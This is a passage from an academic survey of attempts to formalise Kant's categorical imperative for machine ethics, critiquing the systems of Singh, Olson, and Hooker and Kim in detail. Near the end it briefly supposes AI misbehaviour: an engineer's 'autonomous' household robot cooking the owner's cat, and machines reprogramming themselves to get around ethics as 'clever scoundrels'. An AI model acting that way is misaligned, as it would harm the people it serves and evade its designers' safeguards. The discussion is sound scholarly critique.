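Korsgaard argues that Kant misapplied his own test. A murderer who asks questions at the door is probably hiding his purpose, so he assumes you don't know he is a murderer. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would not expect you to lie to him. The lie would still work, so the maxim passes the formula of universal law. Korsgaard limits this result to murderers who hide their purpose. If murderers announced their plans and everyone lied to them, they would stop believing the answers. Singh reports that Korsgaard thinks the right response to such an honest murderer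 is to refuse to answer.

The formula of humanity, however, forbids the lie, because every lie depends on the other person's ignorance, and he cannot agree to what he doesn't know about. Korsgaard concludes that Kant's strictness comes from this formula, and that an ethics built on it needs special principles for dealing with evil. Singh's program contains only the formula of universal law, so it can reproduce Korsgaard's permission to lie but not her reason for thinking that something is still wrong with it.

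Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, replies that if everyone lied to murderers, a competent murderer would not believe you. He knows he is a murderer, so he would expect you to lie, and the maxim would defeat itself. Korsgaard's argument works only if the maxim is "lie to people you believe are murderers", but Pruss thinks people's maxims refer to the facts and only rarely to their own beliefs. For example, someone who values learning from the wise wants to learn from people who are wise, and gains nothing from people who merely seem so.

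Pruss admits that, awkwardly, people in his universalised world lie even to murderers they do not recognise as murderers. He replies that Kant asks us to imagine the maxim as a law of nature, which could operate without anyone having a reason to follow it. This fits Kant's wording but makes the imagined world very strange.

Singh's version of the case names the murderer Bill and the victim Sara. She adopts three assumptions from Korsgaard:

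- Protecting Sara requires Bill to believe that she is not at home.
- If one person believes that another is uttering a sentence as a falsehood, the first does not believe the sentence.
- If everyone acts on a maxim, and one person believes that another believes she is in its circumstances, then the first expects the second to do the act.

The last of these assumptions, which Singh calls the heaviest of the three, follows Korsgaard rather than Pruss. Under it, Bill will expect a lie only if he thinks you believe there is a murderer at the door. On Pruss's view, Bill's expectation would depend on whether there really is one, which Bill knows. A programmer who agreed with Pruss would write a different assumption here, and no one could use a theorem prover to determine which programmer had understood Kant.

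Given these assumptions, Isabelle proves that your lie is permissible. The proof also assumes that your maxim and Bill's are both well-formed and that there is a murderer at the door in every world.

### Eight tests and an older formalisation

Singh wanted to measure how faithful the system is to Kant, so she wrote eight tests:

1. The axiom must not already follow from the base logic.
2. If a maxim is obligatory for one person, it must be obligatory for everyone.
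3. Obligations must never contradict each other.
4. Being obliged to do A and being obliged to do B must amount to being obliged to do both.
5. The system must prohibit acts that not everyone could perform.
6. It must evaluate maxims and not bare acts.
7. It must be able to prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promising.
8. It must be able to prohibit natural acts, such as murder.

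Passing the fourth test guarantees passing the third. If someone were obliged to do A and also obliged not to do A, then by the fourth property they would be obliged to do both at once, and the logic does not allow impossible obligations.

Singh ran the tests on three systems. The first was Carmo and Jones's logic with nothing added, which served as a control and failed all eight tests. The second was a formalisation of Kant that Moshe Kroy published in the journal *Kant-Studien* in 1976, thirty years before Powers's proposal. Kroy had no program, so Singh wrote his version of the formula of universal law in Isabelle. It passed only the first two tests. The third, her own system, passed all eight.

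Kroy's result follows from the part of Kant he chose to formalise. Singh describes Kroy's central principle as the claim that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone. This rules out making an exception of oneself, but a world in which everyone may murder still satisfies it. Olson calls Kroy's rule a more trivial Golden Rule, which forbids doing to others what you don't want done to yourself. Kroy's formalisation also leaves out the purpose of an act, so it could not distinguish a lie from a joke that uses the same words.

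None of the eight tests checks whether the system permits anything. Three check whether it can prohibit various acts, and a system that prohibited every maxim would pass them. The proofs about the joke and the murderer are important because they are the paper's only evidence that the system can return an answer other than "prohibited".

### Checking the definitions by hand

The arrow in Singh's definitions is the ordinary logical "if", which Benzmüller and colleagues define so that "A → B" means "not A, or B". This is false only when A is true and B is false, so denying "C → G" asserts that C is true and G is false. The English denial is weaker, because someone who denies that being short of money gets you money isn't claiming that anybody is short of money.

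This matters for well-formedness, which denies two such statements in every world. The consequences follow in a few steps:

1. If a maxim is well-formed for s, then in every world the circumstances hold, the goal is false and s does not do the act.
2. To will the maxim, s would have to do the act whenever the circumstances hold. They always hold and s never does it, so s does not will the maxim.
3. It is therefore false in every world that everyone wills the maxim.
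4. "If everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective" has a false first half, which makes the whole statement true. The maxim counts as not universalisable.
5. The axiom prohibits the maxim.

None of these steps depends on the maxim's content, so on the printed definitions the axiom forbids every well-formed maxim, whether it is to cheat a lender or to help a neighbour. The axiom also never applies to the maxims that people act on. If the borrower makes his false promise in even one world, or has plenty of money in even one world, his maxim is not well-formed for him and the axiom does not apply.

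This calculation is based on the printed text, and the code behind the paper could differ, but two pieces of Isabelle output in the paper suggest that the code works the same way. The first comes from the test of whether the axiom already follows from the base logic. Nitpick found a counterexample with one person and one world, in which the circumstance is true and the act and the goal are both false. The calculation implies that every well-formed maxim must have exactly this pattern.

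The second is the proof that lying is prohibited, which records its assumptions. It uses the form of the maxim and the assumptions that the maxim is well-formed and that its circumstances always hold, and then applies the axiom. It doesn't use the definition of a lie or the convention of trust, so the same proof would work for a well-formed maxim about watering the garden.

The obvious repair would not be enough, although it matches the English explanation much better. It requires only that the circumstances don't guarantee the goal or the act. There must be at least one world where the circumstances hold without the goal, and at least one where they hold without the act. But Singh defines willing a maxim as acting on it in every world where the circumstances hold. If s is in the circumstances in even one world and does not act, s does not will the maxim, so the axiom would still forbid it.

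Willing would also have to vary from world to world, so that a model could contain one world where everyone acts on the maxim and another where they don't. Singh's code may already do this, since it evaluates willing at particular worlds. Anyone making these changes would need to retest the axiom's consistency.

### Can the premises all be true?

The proofs about the joke and the murderer both assume that the maxim in question is well-formed, and the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim. Yet Isabelle proves that both maxims are permissible. The paper does not give its definition of "permissible", but in deontic logic the word normally means "not prohibited". If it does here, the premises of each proof and the axiom cannot all be true, because together they imply that the same maxim is both prohibited and not prohibited.

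Isabelle can still prove the theorems, because in classical logic anything follows from contradictory premises. The same premises would then yield valid proofs both that a joke is permissible and that it is prohibited.

The assumptions used in these proofs fit this explanation. The proof about the joke uses the form of the maxim, its well-formedness and the definition of a joke, but neither the axiom nor the convention of trust, so it reaches a moral verdict without using Kant's rule. The contradiction may come from the definition of a joke. A natural way to write "the goal does not require belief" is to deny that the goal implies belief. That denial can be true only in a world where the goal is true, but well-formedness makes the goal false in every world.

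The murderer proof uses only the assumptions that Bill's maxim is well-formed and that there is a murderer at the door. Neither assumption mentions your maxim, although the conclusion is about it. Singh comments in the code that the common-sense assumptions go unused because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. But the theorem states that your maxim is permissible, and failing to prove a prohibition does not establish that. As it stands, the proof does not reproduce Korsgaard's argument, because it never uses the murderer's mistaken belief about what you know.

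### What the checking guarantees

None of this suggests a fault in Isabelle. A machine-checked proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the definitions, axioms and premises, but not that a definition matches the English sentence printed beside it. Diekmann points out that the ordinary prose in an Isabelle document gets little or no checking. A label such as "well_formed" or "lie" helps human readers, but Isabelle uses only the formula it stands for.

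Diekmann sees an advantage in this, because readers who trust the proofs can concentrate on the definitions. His own model of the categorical imperative judges actions by their measurable results, and he warns that this probably contradicts Kant. Singh claims to be faithful to Kant, so a mismatch between the paper's formulas and their explanations does more damage.

Singh did check the axioms for consistency. Nitpick found a model with one world and two people in which they are all true. But the check didn't cover the premises that each theorem adds. It would be easy to use Nitpick to search for a model of the axiom together with the premises about the joke, and a failure to find one would be a warning. Another check is to delete the assumptions that a proof never cites, which would show whether the theorem about lying depends on the definition of a lie.

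These checks are possible because Isabelle records which facts a proof uses, a feature Singh values because it makes moral judgements explainable. Here the explanation counts against the judgement. Powers had worried about a consistency test that forbids too little, but the printed axiom forbids every maxim it applies to.

### From a situation to a maxim

Even with corrected definitions, somebody would have to write the maxim. Singh describes her program as the middle part of an "ethics engine". The other two parts, which do not exist yet, are an input parser that would translate a real situation into a maxim and an output parser that would turn the verdict into an instruction.

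Singh's example is a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. In the maxim she suggests, the circumstance is being at war, the act is bombing a factory next to a hospital, and the goal is ending the war quickly. The parser would have to include the hospital in the maxim and leave out the colour of the factory roof. Choosing which details are relevant is already a moral judgement, and it makes it possible to tailor a maxim so that it passes.

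Formulating a maxim also takes social knowledge. Singh uses the example of a man who wants to marry another man. Some critics of Kant worry that the man's maxim fails the test, since sexual reproduction would end if all men married men. Kantians often answer that the circumstance in his real maxim is that he loves a man, not that he is one, and that this version passes. Choosing this version requires knowing that people generally marry for love. Singh suggests that future systems might use rules of thumb about which circumstances are morally relevant, or learn to formulate maxims from data. Learning from data would bring back the kind of opaque judgement that her system was supposed to avoid.

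Singh also argues that Kantian ethics suits computers because it needs little information and represents an act the same way whether it affects one person or a million. This keeps the calculation small. It also means the drone's maxim would be the same whether the hospital was empty or full.

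## Olson's 2026 logic: deriving duties from what an agent wills

In April 2026 Olson posted the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), which can represent an act as bringing about its purpose. Singh's program can represent only that the two are true in the same worlds. FULL also has rules for what a rational person wills.

Korsgaard explained in 1985 why Kant's test needs such rules. A will contradicts itself if it wills both x and not-x, or things that imply both, so finding the contradiction requires knowing what willing x implies.

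### Operators and rules

FULL has four main operators:

- Does(a, act) means that person a performs the act.
- Causes(φ, ψ) means that φ brings about ψ.
- Wills(a, φ) means that a wills φ to be the case.
- For(φ, ψ) means doing φ for the purpose ψ. A formula of this kind is a maxim.

In Olson's logic, "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply only to maxims, not to acts on their own. Unlike Singh's maxims, Olson's have no separate component for circumstances.

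The rules for a rational will carry the labels R1 to R6. R1 plays no part in the three main proofs, which use the others as follows:

- **R2, consistency.** Someone who wills that φ be false does not will φ.
- **R3, closure.** Someone who wills φ also wills whatever φ implies.
- **R4′, preconditions.** Willing anything at all requires certain facts, in particular that the person is alive.
- **R5 and R6, means.** Someone who acts for a purpose takes the act to be a cause of that purpose. The murder proof cites R5 for this step and the false-promise proof cites R6.

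### From one person's maxim to a law

Karli wants money to travel and plans to get it by falsely promising Jan that she will repay it. Her maxim is:

M = For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

To turn this into a universal law, Olson replaces Karli with everyone, makes the purpose a condition and makes the act follow from it:

UL(M) = for every a, if Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a)), then for some b, Does(a, falsePromise(b))

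In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes somebody a false promise to repay. Jan becomes "somebody" because she appears only in the act. In the murder maxim below, the victim also appears in the purpose, so she becomes "any rival".

The moral rule is then a test for contradiction. Karli's maxim, M, is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from a set of background facts, Γ, together with the assumptions that she wills M and that she wills UL(M). This test has the two-part form that Kleingeld finds in Kant. By default, a maxim that cannot be proved permissible is not permissible.

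### The false promise, line by line

The proof needs three background facts:

- **B1.** Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2.** A promise to repay gets a person travel money only if the other party believes it.
- **B3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

It then runs as follows:

1. Assume that Karli wills UL(M).
2. By B1 and UL(M), somebody makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills that somebody does.
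3. By B3, nobody then believes a promise to repay. By R3, Karli wills this too.
4. By B2, promising to repay is then not a cause of having travel money. By R3, Karli wills that it not be.
5. A false promise is a kind of promise, so Karli wills that her own false promise to Jan not be a cause of her having the money.
6. By R2, she does not will that it be a cause.
7. Now assume that Karli also wills M. By R6 and R3, she wills that her false promise be a cause of her having the money.
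8. Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

This is much closer to Korsgaard's practical contradiction than Singh's version is, because the agent wills both that the means work and that they fail. Powers had worried that a programmer would have to give the machine its conclusions, but the background facts here contain no moral claims, such as that promises ought to be kept.

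The weak point is B3. As written, it implies that a single false promise anywhere in the world stops everyone from believing any promise, but as Korsgaard remarks, practices obviously survive some violations of their rules. The proof needs only one other liar, whom B1 supplies in line 2, so it hardly uses the law's universality. If willing the maxim includes willing the lie, as it surely should, Karli's own lie is enough to destroy all belief in promises. The contradiction then appears without any universal law, and the machine is not testing what would happen if everyone acted on the maxim.

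Olson acknowledges that promising can survive occasional breaches, which a logic with only "all" and "some" cannot express, and plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most". B3 could then be revised so that people stop believing promises when most of them are false. B1 would also have to include more people who want to travel, since one other person would no longer be enough.

### Murder, surgery and never helping

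In the murder case, Karli plans to kill a rival candidate so that she will be hired instead and securely possess the job. The background facts are that killing a rival achieves this only if nobody murders the killer, and that somebody else wills to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli, so killing her rival no longer gets her a secure job, and the contradiction follows as before.

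The proof depends on two details. Korsgaard argued that wanting a thing includes wanting to be secure in having it, but here security is part of the purpose because someone wrote it in. Without it, the first fact would not apply and the maxim would pass. The second fact is also a strong assumption. Olson defends it by saying that Karli can never be certain she has no competitors, but that doesn't mean she has one. The formulas also leave out time, so they don't capture the fact that Jan cannot murder anybody if she is the only rival and Karli kills her first.

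In the surgeon example, Karli again has a knife, but now cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life. Cutting would still save lives in a world where everyone did this, so Olson calls the maxim permissible. The example supports the two main claims for FULL, that it judges acts together with their purposes and that it needs fewer built-in moral rules. A machine whose rule was "do no harm" would forbid the operation unless somebody added an exception for surgery. The first claim is less of an advance over HERA and Singh's program, which already record what an act is for. Olson objects that HERA's verdicts rest on an informal and subjective idea of who is affected.

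Olson argues the surgeon's case without a formal proof. Permissibility is harder to establish than a prohibition, because one derivation proves a contradiction, but proving there is none usually requires a model in which all the assumptions are true. No algorithm can settle every such question for a logic with ordinary quantifiers. A program that stopped searching after a minute and applied the default would forbid anything it had not finished checking.

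The surgeon's universal law also shows why circumstances matter. Following the pattern of the other examples, the law would be that everyone who wills a patient's survival cuts into that patient. The patient's husband and the hospital porter would then have to cut into her too, if they will her survival. To rule this out, the description of the act would have to include the surgeon's training and the operating theatre.

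In the last case, Karli's maxim is to help nobody, in order to have time for leisure. The background facts are that everyone wills to have leisure and that nobody stays alive unless some other person helps them. (Infants need feeding, and the sick need doctors.) If Karli wills the universal law, she wills that nobody help her, and therefore that she not be alive. But by R4′ and R3, if she wills anything, she wills that she be alive.

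### Sorting the duties

In the first two contradictions, the act both is and is not a cause of the purpose in the maxim. Olson classes these as contradictions in conception, which yield perfect duties, while noting that some philosophers derive the ban on murder differently. The third contradiction concerns being alive, which any will requires, so it is a contradiction in the will and yields an imperfect duty. The logic also gets the breadth of that duty right. It forbids Karli from helping nobody, so she must help somebody, but it leaves open whom she helps and how often.

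Kant would have objected to the premise, however. He conceded that the human race could survive under a law of not helping. With these background facts it could not, since anyone who wills leisure must be alive, and anyone alive has a helper. The imagined world is therefore impossible, and the case no longer illustrates a contradiction in the will as Kant described it. Kleingeld makes another objection, against Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill. Kant says that the maxim contradicts itself, but she argues that a clash between a universal law and a precondition of willing in general is not such a contradiction. In this proof, the leisure maxim supplies only the fact that Karli wills something, and a maxim of watering the garden would have supplied it equally well.

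The formal definitions may also fail to distinguish the two kinds of duty. A maxim satisfies each definition if a certain pair of statements can be derived from the test's assumptions. If FULL is a classical logic, as its proofs by contradiction suggest, any statement can be derived once those assumptions contradict each other. Every forbidden maxim would then satisfy both definitions and produce both kinds of duty. To tell the two kinds apart, a program would have to examine how it reached the first contradiction.

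The obligation it derives is also odd. FULL defines an act as obligatory for a purpose when omitting the act for that purpose is impermissible. Applied to the leisure maxim, this yields a duty to help somebody in order to have leisure time. Olson reads the result as "Karli must help some agent(s)", but the formula keeps the selfish purpose, and Kant's duty to help others does not depend on wanting leisure time.

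### When willing anything means willing every fact

All three proofs use R3 to bring background facts into Karli's will. In line 2, for example, UL(M) implies that somebody lies, but this implication depends on the contingent fact that somebody else wants travel money. R3 treats it as if it held by logic.

The printed rules imply that a person who wills anything also wills every fact in Γ. If Γ includes the height of Mont Blanc, for example, Karli wills that the mountain is that high. This follows because in FULL, as in Singh's system, "if p then q" is true whenever q is true. Everything therefore implies each fact in Γ, and by R3 a person who wills something also wills what it implies.

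Now take any maxim M, and suppose Γ implies that UL(M) is not yet universal practice, because somebody has the purpose and does not perform the act:

1. The test assumes that the agent wills UL(M).
2. "Not UL(M)" is true in Γ, so "if UL(M), then not UL(M)" is true as well.
3. By R3, the agent wills that UL(M) be false.
4. By R2, the agent does not will UL(M), which contradicts line 1.
5. The maxim is impermissible.

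This result does not depend on what the maxim is about. Suppose a surgeon cuts into a patient in order to save her, and her husband also wants her to live but is not cutting into her. The surgeon's maxim is then not universal practice, so it is forbidden. "Refrain from cutting, in order to save her" is not universal practice either, because the surgeon is cutting, so it is also forbidden. By the definition of obligation, the operation is therefore obligatory as well as forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* shows that the traditional classification of acts rests on the principle that obligations cannot conflict in this way.

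The problem doesn't appear in the printed examples because each lists only two or three facts. But Γ is supposed to describe a world, and a robot would have thousands of facts about its own. Even in the loan case, the problem appears after adding just one fact, that Karli's false promise would get her the money, which is what makes her plan worth trying. B2 then implies that Jan believes promises, and B3 implies that nobody makes false ones. The other person in B1 therefore wants travel money but doesn't lie to get it, so UL(M) is false. This verdict on Karli is correct, but the same argument would have condemned an honest borrower.

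Replacing R3 with a weaker rule would not help by itself. In standard deontic logic, one axiom says that if p and "if p then q" are both obligatory, q is obligatory too. A version of this axiom for willing would work only if Karli willed B1, B2 and B3 themselves. The logic would then need a way to include those facts in what she wills while excluding the husband.

### Can a narrower R3 repair it?

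The standard system also has a rule with the same form as R3 but a tighter condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, obligation passes from p to q when "if p then q" is a theorem, meaning that logic alone proves it. Hakli and Negri (2010), in *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, defend a similar limit on the step from "A" to "necessarily A", allowing it only where A does not depend on an assumption. Without that limit, someone who assumed that it was raining could conclude that it was necessarily raining.

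If R3 applied only to theorems, the argument against the surgeon would fail, but so would the proof about the loan, because it relies on someone wanting to travel and on lenders noticing lies, and neither is a theorem of logic. The false promise would then be permitted, and Powers's worry that a bare consistency test forbids almost nothing would apply again.

The logician Melvin Fitting offers a more promising model, which Hakli and Negri describe but do not favour. He applies the rule for necessity to global premises but not to local ones, such as "it is raining". He means global premises to be logical truths, but for Kant's test we could extend them to include stated causal laws. B2 and B3 would then be global, the premise about the husband's behaviour would be local, and the surgeon would be safe.

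That repair excludes too much, because neither the existence of a rival for the job nor everyone's wish for leisure is a causal law. Without these facts, the murder and the refusal to help both pass. The global list therefore has to include facts about what people want, but not facts about what they do, since the universal law is supposed to change their actions. This seems faithful to Kant, who has us imagine the same needy people living under a different law.

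The term "causal law" is also too loose. Suppose the list includes the statement that Karli's false promise would get money from Jan, and Jan considers a maxim of checking borrowers' records to avoid being cheated. If everyone did this, Karli's trick would fail, so Jan would will both that it fail and, by R3, that it succeed. Her sensible precaution would be forbidden because it would prevent fraud. The list should contain conditional laws, such as "a promise gets money only if the lender believes it", and leave out statements about which methods currently work.

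With both changes, the three printed proofs are still valid, and R3 no longer forbids a maxim just because some people do not act on it. The surgeon's maxim can pass if somebody describes her act carefully enough. But a person must still sort the facts before the machine begins, and a mistake in sorting them can reverse a verdict.

Even a repaired R3 is doubtful as an account of willing. In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) discuss a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and knows it will hurt, but does not intend the pain. They accept consistency, the counterpart of R2, but reject closure, partly because people can intend only what they believe they control. A taxpayer can intend to pay her taxes without intending that the monarch spend them on ceremonies, even if she knows the monarch always does.

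Kant's test cannot simply adopt their view. The borrower does not intend lenders to become suspicious, and he has no control over whether everyone lies. If willing worked like intending in their sense, he would not will the universal law, and the contradiction would disappear. The problem may be that FULL uses one operator both for what Karli intends and for what would be true in the world she is asked to imagine. Consequences, such as lenders becoming suspicious, should follow in the imagined world without becoming things she intends. With two operators, the contradiction would be, as Korsgaard originally described it, that Karli intends to get money by a means that does not work in that world.

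### Murder as the destruction of cells

Olson assumes that somebody has already described the maxim properly, and acknowledges that this is a limitation. How we describe an act affects what we think of it, as when Oedipus killed a stranger who was also his father. Karli's murder of Jan can be accurately described as destroying a collection of cells. Under that description her maxim might pass, because the background fact mentions only murder and the prover has nothing that connects murder to destroying cells. The philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill have argued that choosing the right description probably requires moral judgement. Olson plans to explore the solutions they propose, and accepts that FULL may reduce the need for human moral intuition without removing it.

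## Action plans: Hooker and Kim's rules for autonomous machines

To use Olson's logic, somebody must describe the maxim properly and choose which facts to include. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, who teach business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, had earlier proposed a way to do both. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) gives a rule for stating an agent's reasons. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) adds a method for taking moral principles from logic and facts from machine learning.

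### Facts from data, norms from logic

The proposal began as a criticism of machines that learn ethics from people. Michael and Susan Anderson had trained a system on the judgements of ethicists. In one case, a patient refuses a medicine that would make her a little more comfortable, and the machine must decide whether to tell a supervisor. The Andersons scored both options for harm, benefit and autonomy. Telling scored (0, 1, −2) and not telling scored (0, −1, 2). The ethicists preferred not telling, and the system learned from answers like this how to weigh the three against each other.

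Hooker and Kim object that such scores misrepresent autonomy. Suppose a company could benefit ten thousand people by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. To forbid this, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, but −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. They see no reason why her autonomy should be worth more when more people would benefit from its violation.

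Kim and colleagues add the old philosophical point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to talk from Twitter users, some of whom taught it racist abuse, but that people talk this way does not show that anyone should. Training a machine on the judgements of professional ethicists would not solve the problem, because those judgements are open to much the same biases as everyone else's. The principles therefore need their own justification, and facts come in when the principles are applied. For each planned action, a principle yields a "test proposition" that must be true for the action to be ethical. Surveys or machine learning help to establish whether it is true.

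### Action plans and the generalisation principle

An action plan, their version of a maxim, is a conditional decision: if certain reasons apply, take a certain action. Suppose a shopper sees watches in an open case with no guard nearby and steals one. The plan is:

C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ⇒ₐ A₁(a)

Here C₁ means that person a would like an item on display, C₂ that a can get away with stealing it, and A₁ that a steals it. The arrow means that a regards C₁ and C₂ as justifying the theft. It is not the ordinary logical "if" that caused problems for Singh and Olson. But Kim and colleagues give no formal rules for the arrow, so nobody could run their test as it stands in a theorem prover.

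A plan must state the agent's reasons as generally as is accurate. Suppose an ambulance driver with no patient on board uses the siren to get through heavy traffic to a meeting with the boss. If the plan covers only meetings with the boss in heavy traffic, every driver could follow it and still get away with using the siren, because the situation is rare. But if the driver would also use the siren to collect the children from day care, the real plan is to use it whenever it is important to be on time. If all drivers did that, the city would crack down. This rule makes it harder to tailor a maxim so that it passes, which was a danger in Singh's system.

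The generalisation principle, based on the formula of universal law, then requires that:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

The symbol ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", and P means "it is physically possible that". The formula requires that a can rationally believe that everyone could have this plan while a's reasons still apply and a still acts on them. If everyone stole whenever they could get away with it, shops would lock up their watches and install alarms. The thief cannot rationally believe that C₂ would still hold, so the theft is wrong. A researcher could check the factual part by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.

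The rule's weak point is the word "possible". Even in a world full of thieves a guard might fall asleep, so it is physically possible that this thief would get away with it. Kim and colleagues accept equally remote possibilities in another example, where a driver brakes hard for a pedestrian with a second car close behind. They count the braking as compatible with the second driver's plans because the cars might not collide, even if they probably will. By that standard, the theft satisfies the rule too. The rule forbids the theft only if "possible" means something like "reasonably likely", but then it might also forbid the braking.

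The principle also relies heavily on rational belief. This helps with Olson's problem of a murder described as destroying cells, because anyone who knows what people are made of can foresee the same results under either description. But it makes facts harder to separate from norms. A survey can show whether shops would buy alarms, but it can't show whether denying this would be irrational, because that depends on how people ought to reason.

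### Autonomy and utility

The autonomy principle forbids a plan if the agent is rationally bound to believe that it conflicts with another agent's ethical plan, unless the other agent has given informed consent. Two plans conflict when the reasons for both could apply at once but the actions could not both happen.

Suppose Bob wants to catch a bus from a stop across the road, and he plans to cross if no cars are coming. If the road is clear and Alice drags him back, she violates his autonomy. If she pulls him out of the way of a car he hasn't noticed, she uses force but doesn't violate his autonomy. Her plan applies only when a car is coming and his only when none is, so the plans never conflict.

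The principle also forbids killing out of revenge, because killing someone conflicts with almost everything that person plans to do. The formula of universal law, on Korsgaard's practical reading, does not forbid such killing.

Hooker and Kim's autonomy principle protects a person's plans but not her wishes. They reject the Andersons' verdict about the medicine because telling the supervisor doesn't stop the patient from doing anything she plans to do. If telling would make her lose privileges she planned to use, it would violate her autonomy unless she had agreed to the policy beforehand. By the same reasoning, a nurse who secretly read her diary would not violate her autonomy, though most people would expect a principle of autonomy to cover that.

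Finally, the utilitarian principle requires the agent to choose an action that it can rationally believe will produce at least as much total expected utility as any alternative that passes the other two tests. For example, a driver may want to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap. In some parts of the world, drivers on the main road expect this and make room. Elsewhere it could cause a crash, so waiting has the higher expected utility and pulling out is wrong. Local opinion is relevant because it affects how other drivers behave, but it doesn't by itself determine whether the action is right. If the car drives itself, Kim and colleagues treat the designer of its software as the agent whose plan is being judged.

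### Does true autonomy bring ethics with it?

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, turn to machines that would form their own action plans. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it works without human control, and a household robot of that kind might cook the owner's cat for dinner. Hooker and Kim use the word in a sense closer to Kant's, in which an autonomous will gives itself the moral law. Their argument has four steps:

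1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Autonomous actions therefore cannot be unethical.

The first step is to distinguish actions from mere behaviour. When a person holds their breath to stop hiccups, that is an action because they do it for a reason, while the hiccups themselves have only causes. Hooker (2018), in a longer draft of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, applies this distinction to a robot that has left the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are beginning to rust and a mechanic has advised it to avoid water. If the owner can routinely have such conversations with the robot, Hooker thinks it is rational to regard it as an agent, even if the owner knows exactly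 how its program works.

The third step rests on what Hooker and Kim call the universality of reason, the principle that whether reasons justify an act cannot depend on who is acting. On their account, someone who lies because it is convenient decides that everyone should lie when it is convenient, and the lie then defeats itself, as Kant's false promise does.

Some lies survive this test. Hooker and Kim give the example of the Amsterdam office workers who told the police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was. The lie was meant to avoid tipping off the police, and it would do so even if the police never believed such denials. The example therefore avoids the dispute between Korsgaard and Pruss about what a murderer would expect to hear. But the workers presumably lied to keep the family safe, and Hooker and Kim's own rule requires stating the true reason in its most general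 form. If everyone lied in this situation, the police might search every building where they heard a denial, and the lie would no longer protect anyone.

The step from having reasons to having moral reasons is also doubtful. If wanting a watch justifies one person's theft, it justifies the next person's too. But a thief can accept this and still hope that nobody else steals. Two runners can agree that each has an equally good reason to win, without either deciding that the other should. Hooker and Kim need the stronger claim that every choice for oneself is a choice for all agents, and a consistently selfish person could reject it. They rely on O'Neill's reconstruction of Kant for this part of the argument.

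Other philosophers are still trying to derive ethics from agency, but those who think it can be done do not agree on which ethics follows. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) derives two principles, one similar to a deontological principle and the other to a consequentialist one, and holds that they must be weighed against each other. Hooker and Kim do not weigh their principles, because their utilitarian principle compares only the actions that pass the other two tests.

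The second step has a different problem. A detective can explain a theft by saying that the thief wanted a watch and saw no guard. Hooker and Kim allow that reasons can explain an action without being good ones, but they also hold that unethical reasons are incoherent and so explain nothing. It follows that the theft, like a hiccup, was not an action. People may define "action" this way, but the definition doesn't make anyone safer. If a machine stole money and explained exactly why, Hooker and Kim would say that it was not truly autonomous, but the theft would do the same harm. An inspector would have to check that a machine's conduct was ethical before certifying it as truly autonomous.

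Hooker writes that an autonomous machine will not reprogram itself to get around ethics, because doing so would be unethical. This is true by definition, so an engineer can't learn anything from it about a particular machine. He also warns that some attempts to build such machines will produce "clever scoundrels", and he wants safeguards against them.

Hooker gives up the idea of responsibility altogether. He thinks society should instead ask which incentives work, and suggests that making designers legally liable may sometimes help, even when they have taken every precaution. Since nobody would hold his robot responsible, it could be an agent in his sense without being a moral agent.

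There is also some evidence that existing machines can be good at general reasoning but bad at moral reasoning. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* reports that Chiu and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how well language models reasoned about moral dilemmas and how well they did on other reasoning tests. Hooker and Kim could answer that a model that reasons badly about morality is not fully rational, but this again makes the claim true by definition.

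### McDonald's objections

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, doubts that a machine could apply the three principles. The machine would have to judge what is rational to believe, understand what other agents think justifies their actions, and imagine a world in which everyone follows the same plan. Hooker and Kim had already conceded much of this. In 2018 they left human programmers to apply the principles, and in 2019 they said that a truly autonomous ambulance would have to work out for itself whether drivers would ignore overused sirens. They called building such abilities "an extremely daunting challenge".

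McDonald also argues that the autonomy principle forbids harmless competition. Two guests at a party want the last slice of brie, and the one who reaches the table first takes it. Their plans conflict, so taking the slice violates the principle, even though the first guest has done nothing wrong.

Hooker and Kim could reply, as they do about the bus, that each guest's real plan is to take the slice if it is still there. Kim and colleagues already treat informed consent in a similar way, by writing the possibility of interference into the plan's conditions. But a man's plan to go to work tomorrow also depends on his being alive. If he writes that condition into his plan, someone who kills him out of revenge tonight does not interfere with it. To excuse the guest without excusing the killer, we need to know which kinds of interference people have to accept, which the principle was supposed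 to determine.

McDonald thinks the remedy is to give more weight to the formula of humanity. He offers two cases that pass all three principles but seem wrong. In the first, a buyer accepts terms under which a car keeps the driver locked in unless they are about to do whatever benefits the most people. The buyer has consented, everyone could accept such terms, and the terms maximise utility. McDonald objects that the buyer is treating their future self merely as a means.

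In the second case, everyone agrees that a car facing an unavoidable crash may swerve into pedestrians if there are fewer of them than people in the car. McDonald says this treats the pedestrians merely as means. That is less clear, because their deaths do nothing to save the passengers, who would also survive if the pavement were empty. On HERA's narrow reading, the deaths would be side effects. The disagreement does support his wider claim that it takes moral insight to recognise when someone is treated merely as a means.

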